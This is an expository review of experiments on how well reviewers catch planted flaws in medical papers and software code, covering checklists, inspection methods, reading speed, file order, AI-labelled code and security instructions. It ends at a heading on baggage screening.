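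A checklist can prompt researchers to report a flawed method, but the reviewer still has to recognize the flaw. For example, researchers might state that they assigned patients to treatments by the day of the week, and the reviewer has to know why that method is biased.

A checklist can also help reviewers catch contradictions when it specifies what to compare. Beginners found 61% of the switched outcomes because the tool included a step for looking up the registration, while the journals' reviewers found 11%. A similar step for recalculating percentages might have exposed some of the discrepancies in the STAR-heart report, but none of these trials included one.

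The scale used at *Medicina Clínica* has the same limitation as the checklists. It rates how well a paper describes the research, so a paper that thoroughly describes a poor study can score highly.

### Training, experience and editors' ratings

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, combined results from 22 randomised trials at biomedical journals. It expressed effects in standard deviations to make trials with different scales comparable. Adding a statistician improved the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98) across 105 manuscripts in two trials at *Medicina Clínica*. The estimated effect of checklists was 0.19 (−0.22 to 0.61). This combines the 2007 trial, in which reviewers could ignore the checklist, with the 2011 trial, in which a statistician worked through it.

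Training did not improve the rated quality of reviews in the pooled results of four trials with 616 reviewers. The confidence interval was fairly wide, and results varied considerably between trials. The BMJ training trial included 418 of these reviewers. The meta-analysis used their quality scores on the trial's last paper, not the number of planted errors they found, so the pooled result does not reflect the extra major error that trained reviewers caught in the second paper. The other trials, all at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, mostly tested feedback from editors or mentoring by a senior reviewer, and none counted errors.

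If training does little, editors might choose people who already review well. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, looked for traits that would identify good reviewers. They surveyed 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and compared their answers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews over four years.

Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and a degree in statistics or epidemiology did not reliably predict better ratings. Reviewers at university-run hospitals had 1.85 times the odds of producing an acceptable review rather than an unacceptable one. Reviewers who had served on ethics boards did worse, for no obvious reason. Given a random pair of reviews, one acceptable and one not, a statistical model using all the traits together identified the acceptable one only 52% of the time, compared with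 50% for guessing.

The journal's standards may have weakened these relationships. It stopped using reviewers who regularly received poor ratings, and editors rated only 7% of the reviews in the study unacceptable. The ratings also do not show whether statisticians catch more errors, because an editor who has overlooked a statistical mistake cannot lower a reviewer's rating for missing it.

### AI feedback to reviewers

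*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with nearly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. An AI system read each review in the treatment group and privately suggested how the reviewer could make vague comments more specific, correct misunderstandings or remove rude remarks. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, adding an average of 80 words. In the control group, 9% revised theirs. The researchers designed the system not to suggest new criticisms, and they did not measure whether reviewers found more errors.

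*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI-written reviews at another conference, AAAI-26. The review system's developers planted errors in published papers, and the system caught more of them than a basic language model did. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Neither result shows whether people who read an AI review detect more flaws themselves.

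*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a randomised pilot to test whether AI feedback helps reviewers find problems, though with only 50 students from one laboratory. Each student will first complete a review alone. Half will then see AI feedback while the others continue unaided for the same time. The researchers plan to count both the major problems that students find and the mistaken concerns they raise.

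Even if AI feedback helps each reviewer, it may help them less as a group. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (2026) argues that reviewers who all see the same AI assessment may repeat its mistakes and miss the flaws it misses. A journal might therefore learn more by giving the assessment to only one of two reviewers.

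## Seeded defects in software inspections: reading methods, speed and order

IBM had formal rules for reviewing programs two decades before the experiments at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and the BMJ. Software engineers have since tested many of those rules separately, including those on how to read, whether to meet and how fast to go.

### Fagan's inspections

The rules came from Michael Fagan, an IBM engineer. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) recommended a team of about four: the program's designer, the programmer who coded it, a tester, and a moderator who ran the inspection and preferably came from an unrelated project. The team worked in five steps.

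1. *Overview.* The designer explains the design to the team. Teams could skip this step when they inspected code.
2. *Preparation.* Each member studies the material alone in order to understand it, and looks through lists of recent common errors and clues for finding them.
3. *Inspection.* One member, usually the programmer, paraphrases the material aloud and covers every branch of the logic at least once, while the others look for errors. The moderator records each error. The team does not discuss how to fix it unless the answer is obvious.
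4. *Rework.* The designer or programmer fixes the errors.
5. *Follow-up.* The moderator checks every fix. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan's inspection rates for operating-system code were 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. Meetings lasted two hours at most, because teams found fewer errors after that. The checklists had questions such as "Are all constants defined?"

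Fagan's evidence came from ordinary projects, with no planted flaws. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a program of 4,439 statements found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing (running each part of the program separately) found another eight per thousand, and nobody found any more in acceptance testing or in six months of use. Fagan put the inspections' detection rate at 82%. The true rate may have been lower, because the total of 46 per thousand leaves out any errors that nobody found.

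Few teams work this way now. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes today's code review as informal and supported by tools, with reviewers working at different times and reading only what has changed. On GitHub, a website for sharing code, a programmer submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request. Colleagues read it when they have time, comment beside particular lines, and approve it or ask for corrections. Usually nobody paraphrases the code aloud, and no moderator sets the pace.

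### Six ways to check four lines of code

Researchers have compared several ways of searching for errors. Suppose a shop charges €5 for delivery but nothing on orders of €50 or more, and always adds €3 for islands. A programmer writes:

```
fee = 5
if total > 50:
    fee = 0
return fee
```

The code has two flaws. It charges for delivery on an order of exactly €50, and it leaves out the island surcharge.

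| Method | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Unaided reading | Reads the rules and the code in any order, looking for anything wrong |
| Checklist | Answers set questions, such as "Does each comparison handle the limit itself correctly?" |
| Assigned scenario | Follows a procedure for one kind of flaw, such as finding the line of code that carries out each rule, while colleagues look for other kinds |
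| Stepwise abstraction | Works out what the code does ("free above €50, otherwise €5"), then compares that with the rules |
| Functional testing | Chooses test orders from the rules, such as €49, €50 and an island order, and runs them |
| Structural testing | Chooses test orders until every line of code has run, then compares the results with the rules |

A reviewer using the checklist question in the table would probably notice the €50 problem but could easily miss the surcharge, since no comparison in the code involves islands. Structural testing could miss both, because a single €60 order to the mainland runs every line and produces the correct fee.

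### Reading code against running it

Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, had 59 experienced professionals search a small program for errors, using seven methods. Burke, in *the best ways to find bugs in your code*, reports that the program had 15 known bugs and that participants found five on average and nine at most. The average detection rate was therefore about a third, similar to the medical reviewers' rate for major errors. Group inspection found about as many errors as methods that involved running the program. Pairs who worked separately and then pooled their findings gave the best results for the cost.

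The program was a version of one that the computer scientist Peter Naur had written using techniques for proving programs correct. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, used it again, with nine of its errors, in a larger experiment that added three other programs and had 34 errors in total. Some of the errors were planted and others were natural, and two of the programs had only natural errors.

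The participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professionals who wrote software for satellite ground systems. Each person checked three programs, one by stepwise abstraction, one by functional testing and one by structural testing. Because everyone used all three methods, Basili and Selby could compare them without one looking better just because more skilled people had used it.

The professionals did best by reading. Reading found 1.24 more errors per program than the average for the two kinds of testing (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75). Its detection rate was 16 percentage points higher, and it found 1.49 more errors per hour. Functional testing found 1.11 more errors per program than structural testing. By these estimates, reading found about 0.7 more errors per program than functional testing and 1.8 more than structural testing.

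Reading did best even though the professionals mostly used functional testing in their jobs and the code had no explanatory comments. It had less of an advantage among students. In a group of 29, reading and functional testing did equally well, and structural testing found one error fewer. In a group of 13, no method was clearly better.

Each method was better at finding some kinds of errors than others. Readers found more errors in how parts of a program passed information to each other, and functional testers found more in the conditions that decide which part runs next. Structural testers did badly on omissions, as the delivery example would suggest, and 44% of them found none. The testers' inputs almost always ran nearly every line of the program, but testers who ran more lines did not find more errors.

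Testers can also overlook visible errors when they run a program. They reported only 70% of the errors that their own tests had revealed in the program's output, on the screen or the printout.

Basili and Selby asked the professionals what share of the errors they thought they had found. Their estimates correlated strongly with the actual share after reading (0.79), but not after functional testing. A team deciding whether a program needs another review could therefore put some trust in a reader's estimate of how many errors remain, but very little in a functional tester's.

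### Assigned scenarios

Stepwise abstraction gives every reader the same job. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, tested whether a team would do better if its members looked for different things. They had 16 teams of three graduate students inspect two requirements documents, which describe what a system should do before anyone writes the code. The document for a water-level monitor had 42 known faults, and the one for a car's cruise control had 26. These faults were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted them, so none were planted.

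Some reviewers read unaided, others used a checklist, and members of scenario teams each followed a procedure for one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. The scenario teams' detection rate was roughly 35% higher than the other teams'. Their members were better at finding the faults their own scenario covered and no worse at finding the rest. Reviewers with checklists did no better than unaided ones.

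Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent, a telecommunications company, and again found that scenarios helped and checklists did not. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) did not find the advantage for scenarios when they tested students in Italy for *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*. The benefit of scenarios probably depends on how well they are written for the kind of document being inspected.

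Dividing up the work should also reduce overlap between reviewers, who otherwise tend to find the same easy flaws. If one reviewer is responsible for finding every missing function, the team no longer relies on someone happening to think of looking for them.

These experiments also cast doubt on Fagan's meeting, where he expected teams to find most errors and to achieve more together than their members could separately. Porter and colleagues found that the number of faults first noticed in the meeting roughly equalled the number that a member had found beforehand but the meeting never recorded. In 50 industrial design inspections, Votta found that only about 5% of defects first came up in the meeting. Fagan's teams had used preparation to understand the material, whereas these later reviewers were already looking for faults, which left fewer to find in the meeting. Together with Myers's result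 for pairs, this suggests that teams find more by pooling separate searches than by searching together.

### When checklists help

In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, Akinola and Osofisan (2009) wrote a 156-line program for matrix calculations, checked that it worked and then planted 18 errors in it. Twenty final-year students in Nigeria, who had never inspected code before, searched it online, half of them with a checklist on the screen.

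| | Unaided | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors found (of 18) | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Detection rate | 46% | 33% |
| Average false alarms | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Average time | 59 minutes | 42 minutes |

Akinola and Osofisan reported no significant difference between the methods, but they had combined the students' results into teams of one to four people, which left few teams to compare. In the 20 individual scores they published, the checklist made detection worse, and an ordinary *t*-test gives a probability of less than 1% that a gap this large would arise by chance.

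The students with the checklist also stopped sooner. Both groups found between eight and nine errors per hour, so the checklist group may have found fewer errors because they felt finished once they had answered the questions. This is only a guess, because the study had ten novices in each group and used a single program.

Other researchers have found some benefit. *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) compared unaided reviewing, a plain checklist and a checklist that also guided reviewers through the code. Most participants had little reviewing experience. The guided checklist helped more on a simple task and the plain one on a complex task, but the researchers found no strong overall link between guidance and performance. Fregnan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which reviewers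 saw an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug. The comment reminded them to look for a kind of bug they did not usually consider, and it did not distract them from other kinds.

The medical evidence is just as mixed. Beginners did well with Chauvin and colleagues' narrow questions, but emailed reminders achieved little. Akinola and Osofisan list common faults of checklists that could explain the difference. Questions are often too general, such as "Is the inspected artifact correct?", which gives reviewers no guidance on how to find out. Many checklists also leave it unclear when to answer each question, so one reviewer might go through all the code for every question while another reads it once and answers afterwards. Because the questions are based on past errors, a checklist can also draw reviewers' attention away from new kinds of error. Checklists therefore seem most useful where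 reviewers tend to forget a specific check that they are able to make, which may also be true of some security bugs.

### Lines per hour

The most common advice to reviewers is to slow down. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, examined review speed using records from the Personal Software Process, a training programme in which programmers review their own exercises and log their time and errors. Their two data sets covered 371 and 246 programs. Programmers who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the errors in their code, and those who reviewed faster tended to catch a smaller share. This relationship remained after Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for programmers' ability.

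Nobody assigned these programmers to read slowly or quickly, so the data cannot show that slowing down causes people to find more errors. A careful programmer may both read slowly and notice more, and adjusting for general ability will not remove all of that difference. Programs also differ in how long they take to read and how easy their errors are to see.

Finding errors also slows a review down. Suppose reviewers read 300 lines an hour and spend five minutes working out and recording each error. A reviewer who finds six errors in 300 lines takes 90 minutes, so their recorded speed falls to 200 lines an hour. The slower reviews would then contain more catches, even though everyone read at the same pace.

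Other data on time are mixed. Basili and Selby found no correlation between the time people spent on a program and the number of errors they found. Across students and professionals together, people with more years of experience tended to find errors faster, so some reviews may have been quick because the reviewer was good. Among the professionals alone, those with more expertise were not clearly faster. In Akinola and Osofisan's data, students who took longer found more errors, with a correlation of about 0.56 in each group.

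A proper test would randomly assign how much time each reviewer gets and plant the same flaws for everyone. Until someone runs one, managers can reasonably treat a rate above 200 lines an hour as a warning sign, since a review at 1,000 lines an hour probably missed a lot. But 200 lines an hour is a poor target, because reviewers who are made to spend longer on the code will not necessarily use the time to look for errors.

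### The last file in the list

Fregnan and colleagues did use random assignment to study the order in which reviewers see files. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular projects, files nearer the top received more comments, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as the number of lines added.

The files at the top may need more comments, which could explain that pattern. The researchers therefore wrote a code change of five short files and planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. They recruited 106 participants and did not tell them about the bugs. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, they swapped the two files and renamed them to keep the list alphabetical.

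One bug denied customers at membership level 2 a 10% discount that the documentation promised to levels 2 to 4. Reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding it when its file came last rather than first. The resulting drop in the detection rate depends on the starting rate. For example, if 60% of reviewers found the bug in the first file, 35% would find it in the last. The other bug was a missing "break" command, which caused the program to add a second shipping charge to British orders. The position of its file made no difference to detection.

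The two bugs require different work, which may be why detection of only one depended on the file's position. To catch the discount bug, a reviewer has to remember the documentation and compare it with the condition in the code. Every other country in the list has a "break", so even a tired reviewer might still notice the missing one. The experiment cannot establish the reason because it had only one bug of each type. Participants also spent different amounts of time with the first and last files on the screen.

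Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, asked 1,355 developers from popular open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, what they thought of alphabetical order. Only 10.2% considered it the best order, and 63.9% worried that it might make them miss bugs. Two-thirds wanted to be able to change it. The survey measured opinions, so it does not show that another order would catch more bugs. (Rahman and colleagues also describe the earlier experiment as showing that reviewers were 64% less likely to find bugs in the last file, which confuses odds with probability and overlooks the bug that position did not affect.)

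Developers have proposed putting the largest changes first, or grouping files that depend on each other. Putting the riskiest file first makes sense if someone can identify it. But some file always comes last, and a new order may only change which bugs are missed. If a change has two reviewers, they could start from opposite ends of the file list so that they don't both reach the same file when they are tired, though none of these studies tested this.

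### Code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) investigated whether people read code differently when they think an AI system produced it. They tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations who reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. People had written all the original code, but the researchers injected faults and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without, so the quality of the code could not explain a difference in how they read it.

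Participants spent longer looking at passages with the label. The difference was negligible for short, simple passages and reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line one. The length of their eye movements did not change. Short movements suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so participants seem to have spent more time on the same kind of reading. Several said afterwards they had been more thorough.

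Suspicion may not explain all of the extra time. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it. Some treated the prompt as a small specification, going back and forth between it and the code to check that the tool had done what its user asked.

Trust in AI also affected what some participants looked for. Twenty said they judged all the code by the same standards. Among the other 12, those who trusted AI tools more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted them less concentrated on whether the logic was right. Reviewers could therefore check the logic less if they come to trust AI more.

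The study does not show whether the label helped anyone find faults. Khojah and colleagues planted the faults to make the task realistic, did not count how many people noticed them, and told participants that nobody would assess their performance. They cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. As with the data on reading speed, the causation could run the other way, since a person who has spotted a bug will naturally keep looking at it.

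### Fewer comments per line

Extra seconds on a labelled passage matter less if reviewers have far more code to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined pull requests in open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compared early 2024, before AI tools that could carry out whole programming tasks were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. As a rough measure of attention, it used the number of comments human reviewers left on particular lines per thousand lines changed. It included only accepted changes that someone other than the author had reviewed.

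In early 2024 the rate was about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 it had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for other changes. Those other changes probably include a lot of AI-written code too, because many tools leave no trace.

Reviewers still approved changes in the usual way. Throughout the period, another person reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use. Changes with such signs were reviewed somewhat less often overall, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors. Among accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the share reviewed by a human fell from about half to under 30%, though some of that drop came from new projects joining the data.

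Much of the decline in comments per line could come from contributors submitting more code. The median regular contributor submitted 6,260 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026, 2.8 times as many. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35% of its old level. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but giving each line much less attention.

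Comments are an imperfect measure of attention and a poor measure of detection. A reviewer can read closely and find nothing to say, and a cleaner change needs fewer comments. The line counts include automatically generated files, which people rarely read. Some reviewers may leave routine complaints to AI tools. None of the projects planted flaws, so nobody knows whether reviewers caught a smaller share of the bugs in 2026 than in 2024.

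The volume of code alone makes older standards hard to keep. At Kemerer and Paulk's 200 lines an hour, reviewing the median contributor's code for a quarter would have taken one person 31 hours in 2024 and would take 89 hours now. At Fagan's pace of 150 lines an hour with four people, the meetings alone would now take more than 470 hours of staff time, close to a full quarter's work for one employee. Leading AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

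## Planted security vulnerabilities and the instruction to look for them

A security vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm, such as stealing passwords. A program with a vulnerability often works correctly for honest users and passes all its tests, so a reviewer who only checks that the code does its job will approve it. When researchers planted vulnerabilities in code, telling reviewers to think about security raised the detection rate far more than a day of training did for the BMJ's reviewers.

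### Thirty hired developers

Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to search the code of a small web application for security problems. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types. *SQL injection* lets an attacker insert database commands through an input field. *Cross-site scripting* lets an attacker put a script on a page, where it runs in other visitors' browsers. *Cross-site request forgery* makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, such as a password change.

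None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective, just as academic rank and training did not predict good reviews at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may have been more willing to report a suspicion, in which case a company that hired the developers who caught the most vulnerabilities would also get the most false alarms.

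These developers knew they were looking for vulnerabilities, whereas everyday reviewers mostly comment on other things. *SeRe* (2026), a paper about a collection of security-related review comments, cites a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only 1% of review comments addressed security. Most of the changes may have had no vulnerability to comment on, so this figure is not a detection rate.

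### A warning and a second look

Reviewers might miss a vulnerability because they can't recognise it or because they aren't looking for it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021). They asked 146 participants, mostly software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations. The researchers said they wanted to improve code review and did not mention security. Each participant's code contained one of two planted vulnerabilities, chosen at random.

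The first was an SQL injection. To look up an employee, the program pasted the ID the user typed between two quotation marks in a database query. If somebody types `' or '1'='1` instead of an ID, the query returns every employee, because it now matches anyone whose ID is blank or for whom 1 equals 1.

The second vulnerability was that the program did not reject negative numbers when employees bought vacation days. It calculated the cost by multiplying the number of days by a price, so an employee who "bought" −5 days would receive money.

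Both flaws come from failing to check what the user enters. But SQL injection is a well-known attack with a recognisable pattern in the code, while a reviewer can only catch the other flaw by imagining that someone might order a negative number of days.

The researchers also planted an ordinary bug in every copy to identify participants who weren't trying. Of the 146 participants, 76 found the bug, but those 76 were not significantly more likely than the others to find the vulnerability, so lack of effort does not seem to explain most of the misses.

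After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code had a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked quantity (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

(The paper's text gives 18% for the first-review detection of the unchecked quantity and 40% for the total, but its own counts work out at 21% and 32%.)

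The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, and most of the 13 said they had needed a reminder to focus on security. It helped only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity. Altogether 60 people, or 41%, never found their vulnerability, although they knew it was in fewer than 150 lines of code. Some did not know what SQL injection was, and others mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

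No group reread the code without a warning, so some of the 20 late discoveries might have come from rereading rather than the warning. Rereading alone probably had little effect, though, since nobody found the ordinary bug the second time.

### An instruction before the review

A year later, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with a proper comparison group, reported in *Less is More*. They recruited 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a web service. Every copy had the same two planted vulnerabilities.

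One vulnerability was in the error handling. When a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, so anyone with access to the log could read the user's email address and unencrypted password. Logging errors is normal practice, so the line looks harmless until the reviewer works out what the query contains.

The other was in the password storage. A well-designed program stores passwords as *hashes*, strings calculated from the passwords that are hard to turn back into them. This program used MD5, an old hashing method so fast that an attacker who steals the hashes can test huge numbers of guesses against them. The code includes the method's name (`"MD5"`), so the flaw is obvious to a reviewer who knows that MD5 is weak, but anyone else will think the passwords are well protected.

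The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first received only a general request to take the review seriously. The second was also told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third received the same instruction as the second, plus a checklist of 22 questions adapted from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security. Two of the questions concerned the planted flaws, and some were irrelevant to the code. The fourth received the instruction and a tailored checklist of seven questions, all relevant to the code. Reviewers with a checklist had to mark each question as yes, no or irrelevant, and the software warned them if they skipped any.

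| Group | Reviewers | Found password in log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%, and its total of 80 people who found the MD5 flaw confirms the count of 28.)

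Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made developers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but this figure is an odds ratio. Each reviewer had two chances to find a flaw. The 33 people without the instruction succeeded in 8 of 66 chances (12%), and the 117 people in the other three groups succeeded in 127 of 234 (54%). The odds rose from 8:58 to 127:107, a factor of between eight and nine, but the probability rose about 4.5 times. The 2021 paper has a similar headline, that reviewers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the unchecked quantity. The detection rates in the first review were 65% and 21%, a ratio of about three.

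A 4.5-fold increase is still very large for one extra instruction. The increase was larger for the password in the log, but only one uninstructed reviewer found that flaw, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Detection of the MD5 flaw roughly tripled. At least one of the two flaws was found by 24% of the uninstructed reviewers and 72% of the other reviewers.

None of the uninstructed reviewers found both flaws, so the researchers considered whether they may have stopped after finding one. They repeated the analysis as if everyone who found one flaw had also found the other, and the instruction still had a clear benefit. The benefit also remained after they adjusted for review time, so the instruction did more than make people read for longer.

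In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked freelance developers to review insecure password-storage code and prompted half of them to consider security. The prompt significantly increased their attention to it. Although the freelancers said they felt responsible for security, almost half of all participants wanted to release the code. A similar instruction also helps people who write code. In an earlier experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues, 40 computer science students had to program password storage. None of the 20 given an ordinary task description stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 asked for a secure solution achieved some level of security.

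### Why the checklists added so little

Participants' explanations suggest that the instruction changed what they paid attention to. Among uninstructed reviewers who missed the password in the log, the most common reason, given nine times, was that they had focused on something other than security. One had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". That reason came up only once in the group that received just the instruction.

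Telling reviewers to look for vulnerabilities doesn't give them knowledge they lack, however. Reviewers who missed MD5 mostly said that they lacked knowledge or experience, whether or not they had received the instruction. A checklist may not help either. A reviewer who believes that MD5 is strong will answer yes to a question about whether the program uses a strong hashing method, and one participant with a checklist did judge MD5 a good choice. A question listing MD5 and other outdated methods by name might have worked better, because the reviewer would only have had to look for the names. Some participants searched the web to find out how strong MD5 was.

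Lack of knowledge is less able to explain why reviewers missed the password in the log. The problem is obvious once noticed, so a reminder to check the log should have been enough. Several participants did say that a checklist question had prompted them to recheck the line. Yet the detection rate was 46% with either checklist and with none. Perhaps those participants would have found the flaw anyway, or perhaps working through the questions distracted others. A few participants ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing their review. Of the 76 people who had one, 32 called it helpful.

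The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit from the checklists. Combining the two checklist groups and comparing them with the 41 people who had only the instruction gives a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points in either direction for each flaw. The experiment could easily have missed an increase in detection from 46% to 60%, which would make a checklist well worth having.

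No group received a checklist without the instruction to look for vulnerabilities. A security checklist can also make reviewers think about security, so it might have worked as well as the instruction on its own. The results show only that a checklist adds little, if anything, for people who already know what kind of flaw to look for. That makes it more likely that much of the success of Chauvin and colleagues' beginners came from having a single kind of problem to look for.

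Naming a kind of flaw seems to help most when reviewers would not otherwise have thought of it. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested this by showing some reviewers a comment from an earlier reviewer. In one code change, the comment pointed out that the program would crash if it received a missing value, which reviewers often assume another part of the program has checked for. Of the 21 people who saw the comment, 13 found another bug of the same kind, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see it. In a second code change, the comment was about a mistake in handling an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for anyway. Another such bug was found by 10 of the 22 people who saw the comment and 8 of the 25 who did not, a difference that chance could explain.

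### More suspicion, more false alarms?

The 2022 paper does not report false alarms, so we don't know how many harmless lines the instructed reviewers flagged. The instruction probably increased the number, because a reviewer who expects security problems will question more of the code. In Edmundson and colleagues' experiment, the developers who caught more vulnerabilities also reported more false ones. In ordinary work, false alarms could take a lot of time, since most code changes have no serious vulnerability and somebody has to investigate every complaint.

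Detailed guidance might help more with reducing false alarms than it did with detection. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) describes trials in which people looked for security defects in written requirements for web applications. Inspectors who used a procedure designed for the task raised an average of 4.5 false alarms, compared with 6.0 for those who had only OWASP's general security requirements. In another trial, the averages were 1.7 with the procedure and 5.4 with an existing method of reading the requirements as an attacker would. If tailored checklists also reduce false alarms in code review, they could be worth using even if they don't help reviewers catch more vulnerabilities.

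### What reviewers miss while they look for something else

People who concentrate on security may overlook other defects. The 2022 experiment could not measure this effect, because the researchers planted only vulnerabilities and tried to remove every other problem from the code. The 2021 experiment offers weak evidence of it. Nobody who looked again after the warning reported the ordinary bug for the first time, though many of them had probably missed it in the first review. They may have missed it again, or they may have seen it and left it out because the researchers had asked about something else.

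Spadini and colleagues tested more directly whether a comment about one kind of bug distracts reviewers from others, because each of their code changes also had a bug of a different kind. Their evidence that the comments did not distract reviewers is weaker than it sounds. Across the two code changes, 27 of the 43 people who saw a comment found the other bug (63%), compared with 30 of the 42 who saw no comment (71%). Chance could easily explain the difference, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of 11. They also cite their earlier experiment in which some reviewers read a program's tests before its main code. Those reviewers found more defects in the tests and just as many in the main code, but noticed fewer maintainability problems in the main code.

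People can also miss vulnerabilities when they focus on a narrow goal. In *Write, Read, or Fix?* (Fulton, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), some programmers read encryption code and described its problems, while others had to fix the code and could run a set of tests. Four of the code's six ordinary bugs caused a test to fail, but none of its five vulnerabilities did. Those fixing the code tended to focus on passing the tests, and they identified a much narrower range of vulnerabilities than those who only read it.

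Radiologists face a similar trade-off when they examine a scan for one suspected disease. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on people who fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. In one study, neuroradiologists reading the scans of 60 patients in the routine way missed lesions in 21 of them. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found lesions in an average of 55.5 of the 60. Every patient had a lesion, so the study does not measure how often the instruction would lead a radiologist to see one in a healthy person.

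The same review describes an experiment in which researchers asked 12 ophthalmologists to look for and rule out a melanoma. Eleven of them missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts another well-known experiment, in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, which are small bright spots. The researchers had inserted a dark picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Neither experiment had a group that examined the images without a specific target, so it is unclear how much the instruction contributed to the misses. Radiologists also have no reason to expect a gorilla, whereas code reviewers who are thinking about security still know that ordinary bugs exist.

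Porter, Votta and Basili's results are more reassuring, because their reviewers with assigned scenarios did not miss more of the other faults. But those reviewers read requirements documents. Nobody has tested whether a security instruction makes code reviewers miss other bugs by planting ordinary bugs beside the vulnerabilities and giving the instruction to a random half of the reviewers.

Until then, a team can limit the risk by adding the security search after the normal review rather than replacing the review with it. In the 2021 experiment, participants first reviewed the code as usual, so the warning could not affect the bugs they had already reported. The second look raised the number who had found their vulnerability from 66 to 86 out of 146, but it took extra time. A team that already has two reviewers could give the security instruction to only one of them.

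## Rare targets in baggage screening

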